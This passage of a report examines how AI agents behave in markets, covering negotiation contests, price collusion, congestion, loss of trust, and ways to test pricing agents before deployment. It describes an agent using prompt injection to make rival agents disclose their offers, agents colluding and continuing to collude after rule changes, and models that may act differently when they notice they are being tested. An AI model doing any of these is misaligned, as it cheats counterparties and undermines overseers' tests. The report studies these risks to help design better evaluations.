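GPT-4.5 graded each prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals, and so earned more and created more value overall in the scenarios with several issues, but they got a smaller share of the deals they reached. In the deals they reached, agents with dominant prompts earned more points for themselves, but the total for both sides was lower. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign these styles at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. But the pattern is what one would expect if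 pushing for a larger share makes it harder to find useful exchanges.

The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, putting commands into a message so that the model reading it obeys them. It made other agents reveal what they were prepared to offer, then pressured them with a question from Voss's negotiation method. This tactic is dishonest even if the hijacked agent has no false beliefs about the deal. The agent ranked in the bottom 4% of the competition on other agents' ratings of the experience. The agent's author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

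The hijacking agent did not win, because the judges also counted joint value, speed and the other side's impression of the agent. The overall winner prepared at length before each negotiation by working through its own priorities, acceptable prices and the other side's likely needs. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. If the judges had counted only value claimed, the hijacking agent would have come first. A firm that tests several prompts and keeps whichever saves the most money is using that criterion, so it could choose a similar agent.

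Some developers train agents for a similarly narrow goal. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) concerns a seller's agent that bargains with several buyers at once, looks for the one with the highest hidden valuation and tries to extract as much surplus as possible without selling below cost. Finding that buyer helps the market because the good goes to whoever values it most, while extracting more surplus only changes the price, unless the agent pushes so hard that the sale falls through. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and programs built on probability theory. The probability-based programs earned the most surplus, with aggressive proposals that others frequently rejected.

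### Exploitation and mistakes

An agent may get a poor deal because the other side bargained better or because the agent failed its own principal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured both by having pairs of agents bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price.

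Compared with negotiations where the strong model DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides, weaker buyer agents paid 1–2% more and weaker seller agents received 7–14% less. The second figure is a fall in price, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings, so the sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. The comparison rests on 39 negotiations with an average price of about $1.4 million, so homes dominate it. In each of these cases the same good changed hands, and the difference in price was a transfer between buyer and seller. Both agents were faithful to their principals, but the losing agent was less skilled.

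Other losses came from agents that broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest models, exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Some agents kept haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had named a final price, and some with generous budgets accepted an early offer instead of looking for a better one. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500.

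An agent that exceeds its budget can harm the market as well as its principal. If a phone is worth $500 to the buyer and costs the seller $700, the sale destroys $200 of surplus whatever the price.

Some deals involved both a mistake and exploitation. Many buyers' agents revealed their budgets, although they were instructed not to unless necessary. Sellers' agents, which were instructed to maximise profit, then asked for more than the retail price, and some buyers' agents paid it. One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether a more capable agent on the losing side would have prevented the loss. A better buyer's agent would not have revealed its budget. In the payment-delay example, a more capable agent might not help, because the manufacturer may already know exactly what the delay costs and accept it because losing the customer would be worse.

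*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) suggests that outright mistakes decline quickly as models improve. In its 9,840 negotiations, a buyer who knew more about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The weakest of the nine models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. Overall, agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available surplus, before counting delay. They took about three rounds, where theory predicts 1.25. If each round is costly, that delay destroys 21–34% of the surplus, though software that replies in seconds will usually lose much less.

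A better model did not reliably win a larger share of the surplus. It did within one family, where replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. Between families, the developer mattered more than the model's general ability. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model was the weakest seller against other developers' models. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that better models did not negotiate better. Opus's advantage over Haiku may therefore not hold in markets with agents from several developers.

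In Liang and Xu's experiments, the split depended most on how patient each agent was instructed to be. A principal who needs a quick deal can send an agent that bargains as if there were no hurry. The agent really will wait, so the other side is mistaken only about the principal. If both principals send such agents, they risk losing the deal, as Hadfield and Koh warned.

### Taking the first offer

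An agent's mistakes can also change what other firms compete on. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent looked for particular items and features, such as a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise.

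When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse with ordinary search, and worse still when it returned more results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These totals subtract the price customers pay but don't add the restaurants' revenue, so part of each fall may be a transfer from customers to restaurants, though a meal that misses a customer's requirement is a real loss.

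Agents also tended to accept whichever offer came first. The first proposal won 60–100% of the time, and the third was often never chosen. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although the smallest they report, for GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, was 4.5-fold.

The customers' losses have been attributed to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. That is true of the customers' agents, which were told to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. But if replying first wins the order, a faithful restaurant agent has more reason to reply quickly than to offer better or cheaper food. Restaurants would then spend money on speed for much the same reason as high-frequency traders do. Newer models may compare offers more carefully, which would remove this incentive.

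### Help for people who could not otherwise bargain

Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could help most where one side trades far more often than the other. Someone who buys a home once a decade, for example, faces professionals who sell homes every week. An agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give that buyer the bargaining power of a frequent trader. *PieArena* (2026) tested language models on business-school negotiation cases and claims that they performed as well as MBA students. If that holds outside the classroom, a small firm could get skilled negotiation at very low cost.

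Agents also make deals that people would not bother to attempt, and these deals increase the total surplus however it is divided. Many of the objects traded in Anthropic's office had been sitting unused, and 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service. The small suppliers that negotiate with Walmart's software may also benefit from finally getting a reply. Packative reports on its company blog that about three-quarters of them preferred the chatbot to a person, though this is weak evidence.

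Zhu and colleagues worry that shoppers with small models on their phones will face merchants with large models in the cloud. In their experiment, the weaker buyers still got 3–5% off the retail price from the strong seller. A shopper who would otherwise have paid full price is better off with a weak agent than with none. This benefit could fade if shops raise list prices because they expect agents to haggle, and people without an agent would then pay more.

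A small supplier could gain more from an agent that finds useful exchanges than from one that haggles. The manufacturer in the payment example may have nobody who calculates what a 60-day delay costs. An agent could work this out and offer a 1.3% discount for payment on delivery, which would leave both firms better off. Current models may not find such exchanges reliably. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with information about what the other side wanted understood it accurately but often failed to ask for something valuable in return. Their agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Making the agents state an exchange before each offer did not make the final agreements more efficient.

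## Loss of trust and overload of shared institutions

The café owner buys from shops she has never visited and rarely reads their terms before paying. She trusts them, meaning she relies on them without fully checking what they do. Checking everything would take more effort than most purchases are worth. Trust depends on people not taking everything the rules allow.

Contracts depend on this restraint to cover the gaps in their written terms. Hadfield and Koh describe how people rely on *relational contracts*, informal agreements that no court would enforce but both sides keep because they value the future relationship. A shop can accept returns for any reason because most customers rarely return anything. An employer can invite applications from anyone because applying takes an hour, which puts off most people who have no chance. No written rule requires this restraint, so an agent whose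 objective omits it can act without it and still break no rule and tell no lie.

### Using every gap in a contract

Suppose a shop sells kettles for about £40 and pays £8 in postage and handling for each return. If customers return 5% of the kettles, free returns cost the shop 40p per kettle sold. A shopping assistant told to minimise spending might keep checking the price while the parcel is in transit. If the price drops by £1, it orders the kettle again and sends the first one back unopened. The customer gains £1, and the shop loses that £1 plus £8, so together they are £8 worse off.

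Few people would go to this trouble for £1, but running an assistant costs almost nothing. If assistants raised the return rate to 40%, the policy would cost £3.20 per kettle, and the shop would probably end it. Customers who buy only when they can return the item would then stop buying.

Exploiting gaps can also drive out sellers who treat customers well, much as haggling drove the good used dishwashers off the market in the earlier example. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970 as a "market for lemons" (bad used cars), and the same reasoning applies to conduct under a contract. Here three equally common kinds of seller offer the same repair contract, which promises repairs "within a reasonable time":

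| What the seller does | Worth to a buyer | Cost to the seller | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the next day and lends a spare machine | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Repairs within a week | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Uses an agent that waits as long as the contract allows | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Buyers know that all three kinds exist but can't tell them apart, so they offer the average value, 80. The best seller can't cover her cost of 90 and leaves. The remaining two contracts are worth 70 on average, so buyers offer 70, and the seller with a cost of 72 leaves too. Buyers then offer 60, which only the third seller accepts. The market has lost 18 of the 28 in possible gains, although nobody has made a false statement or broken a contract.

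This result assumes that the better sellers leave rather than copy the third. If they copied her, each sale would create a gain of 10, and the market as a whole would lose nothing. But if the slow service cost 58 to provide, the possible gains would start at 20 and fall to 6 once everyone copied it. The harm therefore depends partly on whether the minimum service is good value for its cost.

### Conduct that is harder to predict

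People also trust others because they can guess how they will behave. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when ChatGPT makes the other person's decisions. According to their 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, 2,905 people played five two-player games for money. In one game, a player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In another, both players do best by making the same choice. When ChatGPT decided, its choices still determined what a real person earned.

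People who knew they were facing ChatGPT made less generous offers, and they trusted and cooperated less. Their expected payoffs were 6% lower than when they faced a human, with losses of 3% to 10% depending on the game. In the matching game, 57% made the most popular choice when facing ChatGPT, compared with 64% when facing a person. The loss was greater among people who found ChatGPT's decisions hard to predict, and experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce it.

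These losses come from how people react to an agent, whatever the agent does. People may react partly by holding machines to a stricter standard. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 people, who judged a low offer more inappropriate if it came from a language model acting for someone than if it came from a person. However, they did not judge rejecting the model's offer to be more appropriate, and the experiments measured opinions about norms rather than behaviour.

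An agent's conduct can overcome people's reluctance to cooperate with machines. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, but less with selfish agents. An agent scored only on its principal's gains seems closer to the selfish kind.

### Applications that cost nothing to write

A tailored job application is informative partly because it takes effort. Suppose writing one takes a good programmer time worth $5 and a poor one time worth $15, and it raises either one's expected earnings by $10. Only the good programmer writes one, so employers can use it to identify her. If software removes the effort, both send one and employers learn nothing from it.

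*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Bids ranged from $30 to $250. Before language models were common, an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. After they became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

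The website launched its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from an employer then fell by 52%. It fell even for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters used it. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not explain the whole fall. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings, which could make it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

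The harm to the market as a whole appears to be small. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learn nothing about ability from applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but total surplus fell by only 1%. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages over the first few months, possibly because the site already limits how many bids a worker can send each month.

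### Congestion

*Congestion* occurs when each person's use of a shared channel makes it slower or more expensive for others. Suppose an agent can send a job application for 1p, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a job worth £200 to the applicant. The application is worth 20p to her, so the agent sends it. Reading it for two minutes costs the employer 50p if his time is worth £15 an hour. The agent has no reason to count that cost, and it can send thousands more applications. In 2025, LinkedIn reported that applications had risen 45% in a year, which many people attribute to AI.

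More activity doesn't necessarily produce more deals. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wiles and Horton in which AI help with writing job advertisements led employers to post more jobs but didn't increase matches. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar problem in a theoretical model, where cheap AI content clutters the market and leaves less mid-quality content.

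Anthropic produced extreme congestion by asking agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many agents took part, but ten agents each making 30 requests a second would reach 2.4 million in a little over two hours. It also doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled. If 117 was its full capacity, the extra requests were wasted but displaced no work.

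Agents running on the same model are especially likely to overload a channel because they tend to act alike. When 30 of Anthropic's agents began building a game together, 18 independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their copy of the code. In another experiment, each agent in a group had to create something impressive, and more than half made one of two kinds of program. The agents ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories and won't all run on one company's models. But shopping assistants still have good reason to send their requests at the same second when a sale starts at noon.

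Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for access or limiting it. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge for each page that software collects. In the job example, a fee of 20p would make the application unprofitable. The fee would also deter some people with little money who write their own applications, so limiting the number of applications per person might be fairer.

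### Prices made harder to compare

Agents that compare prices well give shops a reason to make comparison harder, a practice economists call *obfuscation*. A shop might list a dishwasher at £600, then add £90 for delivery and £40 for a hose on the last page of the checkout. If shopping assistants rank offers by list price, an honest shop that charges £700 for everything loses the sale to this one, which charges £730 in total. The honest shop may then have to split up its own price to compete. Better assistants would add up the charges, but shops could respond by making them more complicated.

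Shahidi and colleagues think such tactics could become more sophisticated as agents improve. They also note that online price differences have persisted despite early predictions that easy searching would eliminate them. The effort both sides put into hiding and finding charges is a loss to the market, even if the page lists every charge.

### Do people leave the market?

There is almost no direct evidence that honest language-model agents drive people out of markets. The closest field studies are about image generators and older trading programs.

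*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large website for stock photographs and illustrations that began accepting AI images in December 2022. The site excluded them from some categories for legal reasons, and the paper uses those categories as a comparison group. In the categories open to AI images, the number of active sellers who didn't use AI fell by about 23%. But enough new sellers joined that the total number of active sellers rose by 88%. Sales rose by 39%, and the estimated quality of new images rose by about 2%.

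Part of the rise in quality probably came from weaker artists leaving. In an article from Stanford's business school, Goldberg says he isn't sure that squeezing out less competitive sellers is bad. The website labels AI images and has people check submissions, so buyers could tell AI images from others. The study shows that sellers can leave while a market grows, but not what happens when buyers don't know what they are getting.

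The best evidence from financial markets comes from a randomised trial. In 2016 the SEC raised the smallest step by which the share prices of 1,200 small companies could move, from 1 cent to 5. A larger step makes fast trading less profitable. *The Fast and the Incurious* (Andrews, 2021) describes Charles Lee and Edward Watts's analysis of the trial. They found that automated trading in these shares fell by almost 11% more than in similar companies' shares. Searches for the companies' official filings rose sharply, and share prices became better predictors of the companies' next earnings.

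Lee's explanation is that trading programs detect when a fund has started buying and buy ahead of it. The fund then earns less from its research and does less of it. The market loses information that the research would have put into prices, even if no program deceives anyone. The trial did not measure how many investors left, and the results may not apply to large companies. The larger price step could also have encouraged research in other ways.

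Reports that ordinary investors left the market after the Flash Crash are weaker evidence. In September 2010, the head of the SEC said that money had flowed out of share funds every week since the crash, though she acknowledged there could be other reasons. According to the Press Herald, investors had been moving from shares to bonds for much of that year, amid worries about the economy and European debt.

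A laboratory study suggests that people would sometimes have good reason to leave a market where programs trade. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) replaced one large human trader in an experimental market with a program. When the program accepted other people's outdated offers after news arrived, the remaining people earned less. When it posted its own offers, the market achieved 60% of the possible gains from trade, up from 35%, but the program kept nearly all of the increase. The program that accepted outdated offers was more profitable for its owner. The number of traders was fixed, so nobody could leave, and people who scored poorly on a reasoning test earned more in markets with programs.

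### Losses that nobody notices

People can withdraw from a market because of a loss only if they notice it. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, participants who couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved about as cooperatively as those who knew they faced a person, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. People delegated 42% of the time. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker agent got worse deals but showed little sign of noticing.

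Trust can therefore survive while buyers' losses grow. If all buyers of the repair contracts expected next-day service, they would pay up to 100, all three sellers would stay, and the market would produce the full 28 in gains. But at a price of 100, buyers would overpay by 20 on average, and those who dealt with the third seller's agent would overpay by 40. This money would go to the sellers, so the market would start losing surplus only when buyers realised what was happening and lowered their offers.

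Surveys of trust are a poor measure of harm. High trust may mean that agents behave well or that nobody has noticed the harm they do. Low trust may be mistaken, as when people refuse to cooperate with an agent that would have treated them fairly.

### How agents could make trust easier

Agents could also make markets more trustworthy because they can check far more than people do. If the café owner's assistant could look up how each seller had handled its last 500 repairs, buyers could pay each seller what her service was worth. All three sellers would stay, and the market would recover the lost 18. Checking would be worthwhile if it cost less than 6 per sale. An assistant that checked everything would replace trust rather than build it, but the café owner could again buy from strangers without much effort.

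Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could also ask questions that people are afraid to ask. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry about how the employer will interpret the question. If every applicant's agent asked every permitted question, the employer would learn nothing about her from the fact that her agent asked.

Checking works only if the agent can recognise unreliable information. Anthropic tested this by having an agent choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted truthful reports, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

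Records of past conduct could give agents some of the restraint they lack. Hadfield and Koh point out that people cooperate more readily when others can see and punish bad behaviour, and that agents currently lack the identity and registration systems this requires. Keeping every record forever could lead buyers to crowd towards a few agents with long, favourable histories and never try a newcomer. An agent might also erase or falsify its own record. And since an owner can start a fresh copy of an agent under a new name, a bad record will deter misconduct only if it stays attached to the owner.

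## Testing agents before they are deployed

A shop that plans to let an agent set its prices can first have the agent trade in a simulated market. Developers already test whether agents tell the truth and follow instructions, but the program in the two-shop example would pass both tests while charging the monopoly price. A test for market-level harm has to include other traders and record what happens to them.

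### Good agents in worse teams

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, the team was a consultancy that wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Each of these tasks came from a case in which an American regulator had acted against a company. In the other two tasks, a team of programmers built a system to recommend news articles or to choose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

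With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. A grader model rated the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents also refused more tasks, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that attempted the task. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

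The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers split each job into parts, and an agent that only had to produce financial projections didn't consider who might get hurt. Second, when an agent did raise a concern, the others often ignored the concern and stopped emailing that agent. A retailer could easily create the first problem by having one agent negotiate prices, another negotiate payment dates and a third approve the contract. None of them would be responsible for noticing that the supplier was losing on every term.

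The gap doesn't appear consistently in every model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly even on its own. The agent teams in their study also shared a goal, unlike rival traders, so the study is only indirect evidence about markets. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) likewise report failures in conversations between agents that single-agent performance doesn't predict.

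### A test for one pricing agent

Suppose a shop wants to test a language-model agent told to maximise long-run profit. The shop can run the test in the earlier market, where the number of units buyers want is 10 minus the price and each unit costs the seller 2.

The tester starts by listing what the instruction omits. Here that includes buyers' gains, worthwhile sales that don't happen, the survival of rivals, and the shop's legal risk and reputation. The tester needs a separate measure for each, because the agent's profit won't reflect these losses.

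The tester next needs a benchmark, here the competitive price of 2, with the monopoly price of 6 for comparison. She can calculate both because she chose the buyers' values and the sellers' costs. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) also uses known values and costs, which lets it sort failing sellers into types, such as those that charge too little, instead of giving each a single score.

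The simulated market also needs something that pulls prices down. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried two simulated markets and could use neither. One was Agrawal and colleagues' auction, where each seller had only one lot per round and so gained nothing by undercutting. Prices didn't change even after Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories. In the other, new sellers opened above the monopoly price, so their prices couldn't serve as a competitive baseline. A useful check is to tell the agents to care only about immediate profit. When Keppo and colleagues did this, prices were competitive, which suggests that the higher prices under a long-run goal did not arise just because the agents misunderstood the market.

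The agent should then face several kinds of opponent, including copies of itself, because rivals may rent the same model, and weak opponents, such as a rival with little cash. The tester should also vary the number of sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. A test with only two sellers would have understated the problem for a market of three and overstated it for a market of five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the two-agent figure (21%), while pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one reduced it to 10%.

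Changing the wording of an instruction takes little effort, and Fish and colleagues showed with two prompts how much it can matter. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer a good way to isolate its effect. They ran three simulated second-hand markets, each with 100 agents, for 30 days and saved the results. They then ran separate copies of each market for another week, with a model under test controlling the same 20 traders under ordinary instructions, sales targets with deadlines, or orders to exploit others.

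With deadlines, the number of agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, which a manager would probably welcome, but all five tested models also tried more often to promise one item to several buyers. Even under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through as completed although the item was missing or in worse condition than advertised, compared with 33.4% under orders to exploit others. A count of completed sales would not have revealed any of these problems.

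Every result in the table below is invented except the benchmark. The prices and amounts are medians over the last 50 periods of ten runs.

| Test (invented results) | Price | Shop's profit | Buyers' gain | Worthwhile sales lost | Runs in which the rival closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 2 | 0 | 32 | 0 | – |
| Rival fixed at 4 | 3.90 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Copy of the agent | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 3 | 0 |
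| Different model | 3 | 3.5 | 24.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy, both told to "protect margins" | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Rival with little cash | 6 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

The agent undercuts a rival whose price never changes, so it appears to compete hard. When it faces a copy of itself, it charges 5, and buyers gain less than half of what they would under competition. In the last row, it charges just below cost until the rival runs out of money, then raises its price to 6. A test that stopped early would have recorded very low prices and missed the rival's exit.

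The final step is to force a price cut and watch the response, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning programs. Suppose the tester makes the copy charge 4 instead of 5 for one period. The copy takes all the sales and earns 12, which is 4.5 more than usual. If the agent responds so that both charge 3 in the next period, 4 in the one after and then 5 again, the copy earns 4 less than usual and then 1.5 less. The cut leaves it 1 worse off overall, so the agent's response protects the high price. If the agent had stayed at 5, the high price would have lasted only until a rival tried undercutting it. The tester should watch several periods because Fish and colleagues found that their agents' price changes persisted, especially under the instruction that produced higher prices.

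An owner who looked only at profit would choose the "protect margins" wording over the original, and she would be very pleased with the results in the last row. The company that sells the agent, or the marketplace where it trades, may have a stronger motive than she does to run the whole test.

### Agent Bazaar

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tried to measure an agent's effect on markets with one number. They simulated one market that goes wrong without anyone lying and another that goes wrong because of fraud.

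In "The Crash", five firms sell the same product for a simulated year. Each firm pays 1 per unit and overheads of 2 per day. About 30 customers arrive each day, look at the prices of one, three or five firms, and buy from the cheapest they see. A firm that runs out of cash closes for good. Firms really sell at the prices they post, so this market involves no deception. If the five firms shared the customers equally and each customer bought one unit, they would need a price of about 1.33 to cover their costs, not counting a tax that the simulation charges on cash.

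When customers compared three prices, 13 of the 15 firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt across three runs. The firms had undercut one another until they were selling at a loss, and the survivors then charged 3.42. With GPT 5.4, 10 of 15 firms went bankrupt and the final price was 3.69. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm went bankrupt and the price was 1.94. A price war that leaves a monopolist can therefore harm buyers, just as a cartel can.

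Karten and colleagues then told some firms to act as a "Stabilizing Firm", which never sells below cost and doesn't follow competitors' prices down. When all five Gemini firms followed this instruction, bankruptcies fell to 7%. But when customers could compare all five prices, more than 65% of firms still failed, whichever model ran them.

In "The Lemon Market", twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers. One fraudster runs several of the seller accounts, advertises poor cars as good ones, and replaces an account when its rating falls too low. The scheme works only if it deceives buyers, so the test is whether the buyers' agents notice. With three fraudulent accounts, the fraudster took less than 5% of sellers' revenue. With nine, it took 10–17%, and buyers made about 6 bids per round instead of 10. Telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the fraudster's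 share by roughly 30% when there were six fraudulent accounts.

The *Economic Alignment Score* is the average of four components, each between 0 and 1:

- stability, which is (1 − the share of firms that go bankrupt) × (1 − price volatility);
- integrity, which is the share of fraudulent sellers detected × (1 − the share of purchases that are fraudulent);
- welfare, which is the market survival rate;
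- profit.

Karten and colleagues scale each component relative to the best agent tested, so adding a new model can change the scores of the others.

The welfare component is the weakest part of the score because it measures whether firms survive rather than what buyers gain, and bankruptcies already count towards stability. Suppose five firms all charge a steady 3, another five all charge a steady 1.50, and none go bankrupt. Both groups get full marks for stability and welfare, but the firms charging 3 score higher on profit. A successful cartel would therefore outscore healthy competition. The instruction not to follow competitors down has the same flaw, since five sellers who all obey it have agreed to something close to a price floor.

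Karten and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, on both markets. Its stability score in the easiest version of The Crash rose from 0.39 to 0.64, and 68% of untrained competitors in the same market survived, compared with none before. In The Lemon Market, the share of fraudulent sellers it detected rose from 88% to 92%. Its overall score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. Larger models did not reliably score higher.

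This shows that training can change how an agent affects the firms around it. The benefit to buyers is less clear. Prices in The Crash settled near 2.00, below the 3.42 that surviving Gemini firms charged but well above the break-even price of 1.33. The trained model also ranked first partly because its training rewarded much the same things as the score measures. It trained against a fixed copy of the original model, so its results against rivals that adapt are unknown.

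### Fixes that work only on new agents

Cahyono's experiments suggest that if a test reveals a harmful instruction, changing it and retesting with new agents could give a misleading result, because agents that have already started to cooperate may continue to do so after the change.

The setting was code review rather than a market. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's work and decided whether to accept it. The rules allowed an agent to accept work only after reading the complete record of it, but the agents could send only short messages, so following the rules meant always rejecting. Each agent earned points when a verdict on either agent's work was correct, and since the work was usually good, accepting earned more points. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents accepted anyway. After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from it several times,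 making one change each time.

The table shows how often both agents in a pair then accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for breaking the rule, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
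| New pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the reward would not fix most of the existing pairs, but a developer who tested only new pairs would see 0% and conclude that the fix had worked.

Replacing one agent only partly solved the problem. After the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted, but the old one still accepted in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the new agent used a different model. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, pairing Q-learning programs with new partners eliminated most of the extra profit at first.

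Memory kept the agents colluding, and deleting only one part of it, such as past messages or private notes, usually didn't stop them. For a shop, wiping everything could hurt the business, because it would also delete what the agent has learned about customers. The shop should at least test a new instruction on an agent that still has its old prices and notes, then compare the result with a new agent's.

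There are good reasons to interpret these percentages cautiously. Accepting a summary was a sensible response to an impossible rule. When Cahyono let the agents send complete records and planted faulty work, agents from the colluding pairs accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so they were still checking quality. In a smaller trial with database questions, GPT-6-Luna pairs almost always stopped once they learned that the reward had ended. Sellers in a cartel are also tempted to undercut each other, which these pairs were not. The experiment shows that persistence is worth testing for, but not how long a cartel of pricing agents would last.

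A fix may also work for one model and fail for another. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of oversight on pairs of pricing agents: recording their decisions, asking them to revise a price once, and vetoing prices. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while asking for a revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three.

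### Differences between simulated and real markets

An agent may behave differently if it realises that the market is a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. It is unclear how much this matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. It also cites evidence that noticing a test and acting on it are separate abilities, so a model that doesn't mention the test could still be adjusting its behaviour.

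Pricing agents are probably easier to test realistically than agents that negotiate by message, because they receive mostly numbers, which the tester can copy from the shop's records. She can also run the test twice, once with obvious signs of a simulation and once without, and see whether the prices differ.

Testing with simulated customers can make an agent look more successful than it would be with real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 airline and retail service tasks. The models gave all their information at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake, so the agent appeared to succeed more often than it did with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another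 scored 92.7.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also less accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

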